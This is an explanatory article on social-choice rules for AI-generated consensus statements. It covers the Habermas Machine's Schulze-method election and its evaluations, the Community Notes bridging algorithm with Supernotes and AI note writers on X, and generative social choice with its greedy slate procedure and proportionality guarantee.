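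Duplicates can also help a position under other rules. The Borda count gives a statement one point for every statement ranked below it. With the neighbours' original rankings, A gets 8 points, B 5 and C 2. Suppose the generator then produces five versions of B, which everybody ranks in the same order between A and C. The four neighbours give A six points each and the driver gives it none, for a total of 24. The best version of B gets five points from all five people, for a total of 25, and wins even though nobody has changed their mind. Under the Schulze method, A still beats every version of B by 4 to 1.

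One generator is likely to produce near-copies among sixteen drafts, so the team had good reason to want independence of clones. But they needed it only because they had switched to rankings. A welfare function gives each draft a number that doesn't depend on the other drafts, so a copy with the same scores gets the same number as the original. Independence of clones is therefore a reason to choose the Schulze method over the Borda count, but not a reason to use rankings instead of scores.

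The guarantee also has a condition that predictions may not meet. Statements count as clones only if nobody ranks any other statement between them. Suppose the reward model scores two wordings of one idea at 6.1 and 5.9 for some member, and an unrelated draft at 6.0. The two wordings are then not formally clones, so the axiom doesn't apply to them, although any human reader would call them the same statement.

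### What rankings discard

Ignoring how much people care can lead to a poor choice. Suppose three members score statement X at 5.1 and statement Y at 5.0, while the other two score X at 1 and Y at 6. X wins the vote 3 to 2. Every welfare function in the α family ranks Y higher, though, since choosing Y over X lowers the score by only 0.1 for each of the three members and raises it by 5 for each of the other two.

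More generally, if a majority ranks the same statement first, that statement wins every pairwise comparison and therefore the election. In a group of five, three people who share a favourite never have to give way to the other two. This is normal in majority voting but odd in a system meant to find common ground, and any protection for the minority must come from another part of the system. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) claims better results for the worst-off member by searching for a statement with that member in mind.

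A ranking also doesn't show which statements a person finds acceptable. If the driver dislikes all sixteen drafts, his ballot looks the same as that of someone who likes them all and ranks them in the same order, and the election always produces a winner. One remedy for the vote among real people would be to add "no statement" as an option. A statement that most of the group ranked below "no statement" then couldn't win, unless the majority's preferences formed a cycle.

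Finally, a ranking omits the reward model's uncertainty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.05 between two scores means the member has a 51% chance of preferring the higher one. The simulated ballot counts that slight preference as a full vote, which is enough to decide a 3–2 contest. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that a future system could consider a range of possible rankings and the model's confidence in each.

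### Against human mediators

The 2022 study compared the model's statements with people's own opinions, which they had not written to please the group. The Habermas Machine's statements were compared with ones that people wrote to win the group's approval. The team recruited 439 participants in groups of up to six, 75 groups in all, and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators had instructions on how to write a good group statement and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The members then compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine, without a critique stage.

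Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. A regression that adjusted for differences between participants and questions estimated the probability at 57.5%, with a 95% interval from 53.5% to 61.4%. The machine's statements also had 36% higher odds of a better endorsement rating and 54% higher odds of a better quality rating.

The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, and people tend to prefer longer texts, but the difference in endorsement remained after the team controlled for length. A separate set of 155 raters, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They found no difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view.

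The machine's advantage is real but not large, and the human mediators were amateurs. The bonus could raise a mediator's pay by about half, which gave them a reason to try hard but didn't make up for their inexperience. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on the machine's speed, as it took seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

Adding critiques improved the statements further. In the three main cohorts, with 1,692 participants and 1,047 discussions, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have favoured the revision only because it came later and they had worked on it. To check this, the team ran a fourth cohort of 245 people, who all wrote critiques and then ranked statements generated with and without the critiques as input. They ranked the statements generated with the critiques higher.

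### Moving closer together

Before and after their discussions, participants rated how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The team measured a group's agreement as the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split four to one scored 60 points and a unanimous group scored 100. Agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main cohorts after participants used the machine. In the first cohort, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

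In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the gap by 40 points, so a rise of eight points is a net change of about one person for every five groups. This fits participants' own reports that their view had not changed in 60.3% of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%.

To test whether people shifted their views simply because they learned what the others thought, the team had another 372 people in 75 groups write opinions and then rate each other's, with no group statement. Their agreement changed by −0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference from the main cohorts was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

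The comparison shows that reading the opinions was not enough. It doesn't isolate which part of the mediation worked, because these groups also wrote no critiques, had no second round and had no shared text to vote on. An exploratory analysis of the human mediators narrows the possibilities a little. When the human's statement beat the machine's, the group converged about as much as when the machine's statement won. The human mediators used no reward model or simulated election, so the team think the caucus procedure itself may be responsible.

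The team then tried the machine on a sample that better represented the country. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions, without expert witnesses. Agreement within groups rose again.

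Every group had the same questions, so the team could check whether the groups moved in the same direction. There was some evidence that they did on five of the nine questions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't move. One worrying explanation for such shifts is that the machine steered people, so the team checked whether groups that had seen more statements leaning towards "agree" had moved further that way. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.15), though with a sample of this size they could have missed a modest effect.

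### The minority's weight

About 77% of the discussions in the main cohorts began with members on both sides. To measure how much each side contributed to the group statement, the team used a text encoder, which turns a passage into a list of 768 numbers. For each question, they encoded a sentence that agrees with the position and one that disagrees, and drew a line between the two. Where an opinion or statement falls along that line indicates its stance. They then calculated how much weight the majority's and minority's opinions would each need for their weighted average to match the group statement's place on the line. If the majority's opinions were at 1 and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.71 would give the minority a weight of 0.29.

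The minority's average weight in the initial statements was 0.29, the same as its average share of the group. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03. The likely explanation, which Tessler and colleagues give, is that the first statement mostly suits the majority, the minority objects, and the revision accommodates some of the minority's objections.

This is good evidence that the machine doesn't just write down the majority's position. However, the measure is rough. It correlated with people's own ratings of the position at 0.64, so it explains about 41% of the variation in them. It also measures only where a statement falls between yes and no, so a statement can be placed correctly and still leave out the argument that a dissenter most wanted to see. And even the ideal of weighting people in proportion to their numbers gives a lone dissenter in a group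 of five a weight of only 0.20.

People's views also drifted towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The team found no sign that this drift depended on how many majority-leaning statements a group had seen.

### How much the voting rule explains

None of these results isolates the effect of the Schulze method, and some cannot be caused by it. The same rule was used to count the votes before and after the critiques, so it doesn't explain why the minority's weight rose from 0.29 to 0.36. The fourth cohort used the same rule for statements written with and without the critiques, so its result reflects the effect of the critiques. Groups also converged with human mediators, who used no rule to choose their wording.

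The team's ablations, which remove one component at a time, come closer. According to the LessWrong explainer, they compared four versions of the machine, with and without fine-tuning of the generator and with and without the simulated election. One version used the election without fine-tuning, whereas none of the 2022 experiments had reranked drafts from a model that wasn't fine-tuned. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements people endorsed highly. But the election includes both the reward model's predictions and the rule that counts them, and the version without it in effect took a single draft at random. Using the same predictions to pick the draft with the highest mean out of sixteen might have done equally well.

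The explainer describes one of these sessions, on whether voting should be compulsory. In the first round, the full machine's statement won. It mostly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government find other ways to raise turnout, an idea no participant had mentioned. This compromise came from the generator rather than the voting rule. In the second round, a statement from the version with no election won, although by then all the statements were very similar. Four of the five participants ended up opposing fines for people who don't vote. The fifth, who took no part in the critiques, still disagreed.

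Comparing the machine with its 2022 predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of the rule either, because the team also changed the reward model's size, the training data and the number of rounds. In the one 2022 case with published ratings, the smoking ban, the Schulze method would have picked the same statement as the welfare functions. That statement beats one rival 4 to 0 and each of the others 3 to 1.

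A direct test would need only one set of sixteen drafts and one set of predictions. It would pick one winner by the Schulze method and another by the mean, and show people both whenever they differ. How often they differ would be informative by itself. DeepMind has published the questions and the participants' ratings, so other teams could start without recruiting anyone.

The accuracy of the predictions probably matters more than the rule. Tessler and colleagues compared their small, fine-tuned reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a far larger and more modern Google model, which they used without further training. They prompted Gemini to rank the candidate statements directly, and also ranked the statements by the probability Gemini assigned to each text. Both methods predicted people's rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the fine-tuned model. The result dates from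 2024, so it is weak evidence of what the models of 2026 could do with the same prompt. It does show that a model with 1.4 billion parameters could learn something about people's rankings that a much more capable model had not learned from general training.

### Endorsement as a goal

The machine's success depends mostly on how many people endorse its statements, and several critics think this is the wrong thing to maximise. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who sit alone and exchange text with a machine are not deliberating. He sees deliberation as a social process in which friction between people helps them understand what the others value. He objects that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other more, so it cannot show whether a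 group worked through its disagreement or just found wording that hid it. He also worries that people who see the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

Tessler and colleagues accept part of this. Their article already acknowledges that private mediation may lose the chance to build relationships, and the 2026 essay agrees that trust and empathy between participants are largely absent. The essay leaves open whether trust and empathy are needed to produce a good proposal or to get people to stand by one later. It also cites the study's exit surveys, in which participants frequently reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. These results address Sætra's question about understanding better than the others, since people can learn what someone thinks without respecting them for it.

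A related objection is that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Habermas treated a kind of consensus as a precondition for the discourse that should guide deliberation. A system that optimises for agreement may also conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with each other.

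The researchers reply that common ground is less than consensus. In the essay, it consists of propositions that people accept for the sake of a conversation without necessarily believing them. A group statement could list where the members agree and disagree, which would give them an agenda for the next discussion. People might also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, whatever they think of the content. The statement is only a proposal, which the members can reject.

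The Habermas Machine could produce a statement that sets out a disagreement honestly, but its simulated election doesn't favour such statements. The reward model learned which statements people rank higher, so an honest statement will win only if it outranks a smoother one that hides the disagreement. To map the disagreement, the team would need to collect ratings of how well statements do that and train the model on them.

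Other critics question the values built into the design. Palomo Hernández examines the machine's norms, some of which enter through the aggregation method, and what they imply for deliberation. The Habermas Machine article calls the machine fair because each participant's simulated vote has equal weight. Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, dispute that this is enough. For example, a speed limit affects the driver's income but only his neighbours' comfort, yet an election gives him one vote in five. A welfare function would take the strength of his objection into account if the scores reliably reflected it, but it too would give his higher stakes no extra weight unless he expressed them.

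The essay's answer to such complaints is that the voting rule is visible and the system's operators can replace it, for example with one that explicitly amplifies the minority. That is an advantage over a chatbot that weighs the opinions in some unknown way, but someone still has to decide how much amplification is right.

The machine's makers hope to use it with far larger groups, but the essay warns that maximising endorsement among thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. One of its proposals is to work in stages. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for the whole group. People could inspect the result at every stage. But a position can win through several stages with only minority support overall. If each statement followed its majority,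 a position could win with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 residents out of a thousand. Random seating would make such an extreme case very unlikely, and the machine's statements give minorities some weight. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies a different limit, the time people have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and explores having AI representatives deliberate for them.

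## Supernotes: choosing fact-checking notes that opposed raters would both find helpful

If a majority shares a favourite statement, that statement always wins the Habermas Machine's election. X, formerly Twitter, uses a rule that makes it much harder for a majority to decide the outcome alone. In its Community Notes feature, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to the public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, which researchers call bridging. Supernotes, a 2024 system, applies the same rule to predicted ratings to choose among notes written by a language model.

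The feature started in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable, and a large group of like-minded raters could reach that threshold on their own. The platform switched to bridging on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examines this change. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who developed the new rule, explain how it works in *Birdwatch* (2022).

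### The formula

The rule predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

r̂(u, n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept i_u is how lenient the rater is. The rater factor f_u is the rater's position on a line, and the note factor f_n is the note's slant on the same line. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept i_n is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency don't explain, and is the note's score.

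Nobody tells the system which side a rater is on. It fits all the numbers together, a technique called matrix factorisation, and people who judge the same notes alike end up close to each other. On X the line turns out to run roughly from the political left to the right. The fit minimises

Σ (r − r̂)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²),

where the first part is the prediction error and the rest is a penalty on large numbers. The penalty on intercepts, λ_i = 0.15, is five times the penalty on factors, λ_f = 0.03. The model therefore explains a rating by viewpoint whenever it can, and credits the note itself only with what remains.

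For example, suppose μ is 0.5, everyone is equally lenient, and earlier ratings have placed one camp at +1 and the other at −1. Nine raters from the first camp call a note helpful and nobody else rates it. Their ratings are 0.5 above μ, so i_n + f_n should be about 0.5. Every way of splitting that 0.5 fits the ratings equally well, so the model uses the split with the smallest penalty, which gives the factor five times as much as the intercept. The note gets a factor of 0.42 and a score of only 0.08, and ninety more approvals from the same camp would not raise the score.

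One approval from the other camp raises the note's score to 0.48. The model predicts μ + i_n − f_n for that rater, so i_n − f_n must now be about 0.5 too. Only an f_n near zero satisfies both conditions. If that tenth rater calls the note unhelpful instead, the score drops to zero.

In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful at an intercept of 0.40 or more and as not helpful at −0.08 or less. Anything between needed more ratings. (The example's value of μ is made up, so its scores can't be held against these thresholds.)

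The rater intercept also addresses a problem with pairwise training, which leaves an unknown constant in each person's scores. Here people give absolute ratings to many notes, so the model can estimate how generous each rater is and subtract that estimate. However, it also treats someone who honestly finds most notes bad as merely a harsh rater.

### Nine raters against three

Suppose a post claims that a town's 20 mph limit has doubled accidents. Note P calls the post a lie spread by the car lobby. Note Q points out that the figure covers a single street and links to the numbers for the whole town. Nine raters belong to the camp at +1 and three to the camp at −1, and they rate both notes as follows:

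| Note | Helpful, large camp | Helpful, small camp | Mean rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 of 9 | 0 of 3 | **0.75** | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Q | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.00 | **0.16** |

The mean picks P, the large camp's note, and the bridging rule picks Q.

To see why, suppose we plot each note's ratings against the raters' positions and draw the best straight line through them. The note factor is the line's slope, and the intercept is its height above μ at the midpoint between the camps. For P, the line rises from 0 at the small camp to 1 at the large one and passes the midpoint at 0.5, which equals μ. For Q, the line is flat at 0.67. The height at the midpoint is almost exactly halfway between the two camps' average ratings, regardless of how many people are in each camp. If ninety more raters from the large camp approved of P, its mean rating would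 rise to 0.97, but its intercept would barely change.

### Bridging and the minimum over camps

A more direct way to protect the small camp is to apply the egalitarian rule to camps instead of people. For a statement s and a set of groups, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, define max-min agreement as

a_min(s) = the smallest share, over all the groups, of members who agree with s,

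and rank statements by it. It gives P zero and Q two thirds, so it agrees with the bridging rule about these two.

The rules differ on a third note, R, which all nine members of the large camp and one member of the small camp find helpful. R's intercept is 0.16, the same as Q's, because the large camp's higher approval offsets the small camp's lower approval. The minimum rule ranks Q well above R, at 67% to 33%. The intercept by itself therefore behaves more like a utilitarian rule that gives each camp, rather than each person, equal weight, even though people often describe bridging as approval from both sides.

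Even that equality depends on where the camps stand. If the small camp were at −2 instead of −1, the midpoint of the scale would be closer to the large camp, whose opinion would then count twice as much as the small camp's. P's intercept would rise from zero to 0.16, matching Q's, although every member of the small camp still rejects P. Extra checks limit this effect. X now also requires the absolute value of the note factor to be below 0.5, and Konya and colleagues score a statement by its distance from a point with a high intercept and no slant.

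In 2024 they worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who proposed statements and voted on one another's. The minimum rule needs a list of groups and doesn't protect people who belong to none of them. If more groups are listed, by age, gender or religiosity, a single low and possibly wrong prediction for one subgroup can exclude a statement that bridges the main divide. The team therefore used both rules and kept every statement that passed either one. A language model distilled these into collective statements, and at least 84% of participants on each side supported the final ones.

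Matrix factorisation needs no list, and it counts people in neither camp. The product f_u × f_n is zero for a rater at the midpoint, so only the intercept can explain that person's ratings. If all twelve raters liked a note and two more at the midpoint rejected it, its intercept would fall from 0.49 to 0.31, somewhat more than its mean would. But those two raters count only as individuals, so a note can still pass despite the objections of a small group in the middle.

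The rule can also leave out habitual dissenters. In the 2022 version, the system first gave every note a provisional label, then dropped raters who had matched those labels in less than 66% of their early ratings, along with people whose own notes had done badly. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. They probably removed many careless or malicious people, but the 66% threshold would also exclude someone who often disagrees with the consensus for good reasons.

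### Disagreements the line cannot show

A single line can represent only one kind of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues used one because their data were sparse and a second axis improved predictions very little, but they expected to add more axes as the number of contributors grew. The data have since grown, and Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that one axis is no longer enough. On a later, smaller data release, a second axis cut the error on unseen ratings by 6%, while a third cut it by only 0.3%.

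They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and the mainstream press, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They have no direct measure of trust, and part of the axis may reflect region or language. There is stronger evidence for the axis itself than for this interpretation, because a second dimension learned from other topics predicted how raters would judge held-out notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine.

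Two people can share a political position and still differ on whether to believe an official statistic. If both find a note helpful, they have agreed despite a real difference, but the model doesn't count this as bridging because it places them at the same point. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. Of the fifth of these notes with the least disagreement on the second axis, X had published 71.5%, compared with 11.7% of the fifth with the most.

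Adding the second axis would not by itself get those notes published. Their intercepts are also low in the two-axis fit, and some may be less helpful. But the one-axis model misses the support they get from people at one end of the second axis. X would have to decide how to use that information. It could require agreement across both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or accept agreement across either, which would be looser.

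Finding notes that opposed raters both consider helpful also requires raters on both sides. Notes in Greek get a median of 19 ratings, against 37 for all notes, and X publishes fewer of them. The gap in publication disappears after adjusting for the number of ratings. The problem is a shortage of raters, which no selection rule would fix.

### What changed when X changed the rule

The 2022 DeepMind test found no reliable difference between welfare functions. Community Notes offers a better chance of finding one, because many posts divide their readers and the old 84% rule ignored that division. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some of them misleading posts with a note and others the same posts without one. Notes chosen by the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 41% for notes chosen by matrix factorisation.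 Republicans found the matrix factorisation notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the baselines, and Democrats about three.

The 41% reduction is probably an overestimate, because the team used the same survey to choose among eight candidate algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. In a new survey of 15,935 people the following April, the reduction was 26%, though that survey also included notes that scored too low for publication.

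Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the switch to the bridging rule, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. The new rule settled the status of fewer notes, as expected of a rule that demands broader agreement. Contributors and notes also became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people active in both periods, which may mean that contributors adapted to what the rule rewards. The share of negative interactions rose from 0.32 to 0.39, although these were less closely tied to the division between camps. Independent evaluators scored a sample of 80 notes from after the switch higher on average than 80 from before (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Other things on the platform changed in the same months, so the comparison can't show that the rule caused any of these differences.

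### Supernotes

The rule is so demanding that most posts with proposed notes never display one. Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% do, on average 26 hours after the post appeared. Sometimes the proposed notes together contain the right facts, but each is too partisan or incomplete to win over both sides. Supernotes tries to write a note that both sides would find helpful.

A language model writes many candidate notes that combine the notes people have proposed for a post. A personalised model then predicts how each member of a simulated jury of raters would judge each candidate. The system applies the Community Notes scoring rule to these predicted ratings as if they were real and shows the candidate that scores best.

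Supernotes also uses reranking, with notes as the candidate statements and bridging as the aggregation rule. Michiel Bakker, the first author of the 2022 DeepMind study, worked on it with Jay Baxter of the Community Notes team and two others. Unlike the participants in DeepMind's studies, Community Notes raters haven't written opinions for the model to read, but their past ratings are public. The bridging rule needs ratings, which a new note doesn't have, so Supernotes uses the simulated jury instead.

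Prediction errors matter more for jurors from the smaller camp. With nine jurors from one camp and three from the other, a wrong prediction about one of the three moves the intercept three times as far as a wrong prediction about one of the nine. The designer of a simulated jury can correct this imbalance by adding jurors from the smaller camp, which isn't possible in real voting. But more jurors don't help if the model misunderstands what the whole camp objects to.

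Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, count Supernotes among several studies in which notes written by language models matched or, under certain conditions, beat human-written ones. All were offline tests, and the Supernotes test used recruited participants. Recruits may guess what the researchers hope to find and rate accordingly. They also read whatever the researchers give them, while a note on X has to attract volunteer raters before the post has finished spreading.

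### AI writers on X

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes alongside people in the live system. Only people would rate the notes, and their ratings would help improve the models. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025, and anyone can now build one. X labels notes from AI writers as AI-generated and scores them by the same rule as human-written notes.

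Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months from November 2025. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. X published 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but this comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and its notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The scoring rule applies the same penalty regardless of the number of ratings, so it pulls the scores of notes with few ratings more strongly towards zero.

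To make the comparison fairer, they recomputed the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.019 higher after adjusting for the post (p = 0.010). They also became publishable slightly more often (2.4% against 1.9%), but chance could explain that difference.

The ratings themselves favoured the AI notes more clearly, but unevenly across camps. On the scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral raters and 0.095 higher among left-leaning ones, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. When the analysis treats a rater's position as a continuous number, the advantage vanishes at about 0.55 on the right and 1.0 on the left, and raters beyond those points prefer the human notes. The AI notes therefore gained more among raters near the middle than among those at the extremes. This is enough to improve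 a note's intercept, but a rule based only on the less satisfied camp's ratings would show much less progress.

X's own team has since built a much larger AI writer, called Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using 22% of the ratings. It takes up to three drafts from each of two language models and keeps the best from each. Other models then filter out notes that seem unlikely to succeed.

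Unlike Supernotes, X's system doesn't put its drafts before a simulated jury. The model that picks the best draft gives each note one score for the whole community. It learned from past ratings and outcomes which notes tend to pass, so the bridging rule is built into its training data, and X would have to retrain it to favour notes that suit a different rule. Real raters still make the final decision, but they have less time because another model deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. That model groups ratings by whether they come from the left, middle or right of the line, so a note that appeals only to people on the second axis may be deleted before it has enough ratings to show that appeal.

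Of the posts that had a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors saw the AI's note and thought it was good enough. But some contributors may never have noticed the post, or may have stopped writing notes because an AI usually proposed one first. The figures are consistent with all of these explanations. Another 30% of these posts had no note proposed by an AI, so coverage still depends heavily on people.

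## Generative social choice: several statements that represent a divided group

Every system described so far produces one text, whether a group statement or a note under a post. On some questions no single text will satisfy both sides, so it might be better to publish several, each for a different part of the group. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives the example of Polis, an online platform that Taiwan and Australia have used in national policymaking. Its users submit statements and vote on one another's, and the platform reports a selection that covers the main viewpoints. The paper is the sequel to *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), which widens the choice from the statements people submit to every statement a language model could write.

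Both papers call the output, a set of k statements, a slate. Choosing a slate is like electing a committee instead of a president, and the usual aim is proportionality. If a fifth of the voters share a view, about a fifth of the seats should go to people who hold it.

### Two queries and a guarantee

Fish and colleagues separate the mathematics from the engineering by assuming two operations, called queries, that always return the right answer. The discriminative query, DISC(i, α), returns uᵢ(α), person i's score for statement α, which a personalised reward model estimates. The generative query, GEN(S, r), takes a set of people S and a number r. Of all possible statements, it returns the one whose r-th highest score among those people is greatest.

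The number r sets how many people must like the statement. With r = 1, the query may return a text that one person loves and everyone else dislikes. With r = 20 in a set of a hundred, it searches for the text that some twenty people like as much as possible, regardless of what the other eighty think.

The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. A slate of k statements for n people has it if we can match each person to one statement on the slate so that two conditions hold:

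- Each statement has n/k people, rounded up or down.
- There is no group of at least n/k people, statement α and threshold θ such that everyone in the group scores α at θ or higher and scores their own matched statement below θ.

Roughly, if a group is large enough to deserve a statement and all its members would support the same one to at least a certain level, the slate must already serve at least one of them at that level.

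The first condition, balance, keeps the slate proportional. Suppose 18 of 20 people want lower speed limits and 2 don't, and a slate of four has two statements for each side. Without the balance condition, everyone could be matched to a statement they like, and the slate would pass. The condition requires ten people to be matched to the two statements against lower limits, and at least eight of them want lower limits. Five people are enough to claim a statement, so the slate fails.

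The common threshold θ weakens the second condition. Someone who rates their own statement 5 and a new text 7 can't join a complaint in favour of the new text if another member of the group rates it only 4. A stronger condition would let a group object whenever all its members prefer the new text to their own statements, but Boehmer and colleagues explain that sometimes no slate satisfies this condition, and that finding out whether one exists is computationally hard.

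### The greedy procedure

The procedure builds a slate of k statements for n people, one statement at a time. Each round, it adds the statement whose r-th highest score among the remaining people is greatest, where r is about n/k. It then matches that statement to the r remaining people who score it highest, removes those people, and repeats until the slate is full.

If k = 1, then r = n. The n-th highest of n scores is the lowest, so the procedure becomes the egalitarian rule. With a larger k, the procedure applies the same standard within each matched group, and a group's statement no longer has to satisfy people outside the group.

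For the five neighbours and their three candidate statements, k = 2 gives n/k = 2.5, so one statement gets three people and the other gets two:

| Round | People left | Score that counts | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | Third highest | **7** | 6 | 4 | A, for three of the four who want slower traffic |
| 2 | The fourth of them and the driver | Second highest | 1 | 3 | **4** | C, for both |

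People's scores for the statements matched to them are 7, 7, 7, 4 and 4. The mean is 5.8, the same as for A alone, and the lowest score is 4, the same as for C alone. This doesn't resolve the conflict between the rules, because each score covers only the statement matched to that person, and the driver would still have to live with A if the council adopted it.

The fourth neighbour does badly because he likes A as much as the other three do, but the balance condition assigns him a statement he is indifferent to. Choosing B in the second round would have raised the total by a point, since he gives it a 6 and the driver gives it a 3, but the procedure chooses by the lower of the two scores. With real queries, the generator could write a new statement for these two people in the second round rather than being limited to A, B and C.

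The published pseudocode has a small error when groups differ in size. It correctly removes three people and then two, but it always uses the score at rank n/k, rounded up. In the last round, it would therefore look up the third-highest score among two people, which doesn't exist. The table uses the obvious fix, which is to take the lowest score among the people left.

The guarantee still holds despite the slip because it doesn't cover the last two people. A group needs at least 2.5 members to have a claim, so in practice three, and any three neighbours include someone already matched to A who rated it 7. A slate with two copies of A would also satisfy the guarantee. For the guarantee to cover one dissenter in a group of five, the slate would need five statements.

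### Why the procedure works

To prove this, take any group of at least n/k people who would all score some statement α at θ or higher. The procedure eventually removes everyone, so consider the first round in which it removes a member of this group. The whole group is still present when that round begins, so at least r of the remaining people score α at θ or higher. The generative query could have returned α, so the r-th highest score for the statement it did return must be at least θ. The removed member is among the r people who score that statement highest, so they score it at θ or higher. The group therefore can't complain, because one of its members has a statement that meets the threshold.

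The argument depends on two assumptions. The generative query must find the best of all possible statements, because any statement it overlooks could be the one a group wants. The discriminative query must identify the right people, or the procedure will remove someone who dislikes the statement and record that person as satisfied.

The levels of the scores must also be comparable across people, as under the egalitarian rule, because the procedure ranks people by their scores and applies the same θ to everyone. If a reward model trained on comparisons set all of one person's scores too high, that person would seem to love the first statement, and the procedure would remove them in the first round.

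The generative query has to read the opinions of everyone who remains, which is difficult in practice because language models in 2023 could read only a limited amount of text. Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can give the guarantee if each query can read the opinions of only slightly fewer than n/k people. In their proof, there is one statement that everybody likes and, for every small set of people, a statement that only they like. The people in a small set like both statements equally, so a query that reads only their opinions may return the narrow one every time. Even if a query can read the opinions of an eighth of the population, the number of queries required can grow exponentially.

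Real opinions are presumably less chaotic. The paper measures their complexity by the VC dimension d from learning theory, which here is the size of the largest set of people that statements can divide in every possible way. This means that for any subset, there is a statement that its members score above some threshold and the rest of the set scores below it. If people and statements are points in a space with three axes, such as economic, social and religious outlook, and people prefer statements close to them, d is 4. Each query then needs only a random sample of people. The sample size is a constant times k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and it doesn't depend on the population size. For five statements, d = 4 and a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 people before multiplying by the constant, so the result is relevant to a national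 consultation but not to a town meeting.

### The pilot on chatbot personalisation

In November 2023, with funding from OpenAI, the team tried the procedure on the question of how far a chatbot should adapt to its user. They recruited 100 US residents, balanced by age, gender and race. The participants considered three scenarios, answered four questions in their own words and rated six example statements, which GPT-4 had written without seeing anybody's answers. They rated each statement by how far it captured their "full opinion", from "not at all" (0) to "perfectly" (4). This is more demanding than asking for agreement, because people can easily agree with a vague statement that leaves out most of what they think.

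The discriminative query was a prompt to the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained on human feedback. The prompt contained a participant's answers, the example statements with that participant's ratings and explanations, and then the new statement. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the model's probability that it would be the next word.

Fish and colleagues checked these predictions by hiding one of each participant's six ratings at a time and predicting it from the rest, which gave 600 tests. The predictions were usually within one step of the actual rating, though their averages leaned towards the middle of the scale. They point out that this distortion is harmless if it preserves the order of the scores. But the test pools all six statements, so some of the apparent accuracy may come from detecting which statements are popular and which participants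 rate generously. The procedure depends on a harder task, identifying which of the remaining people like one particular statement most.

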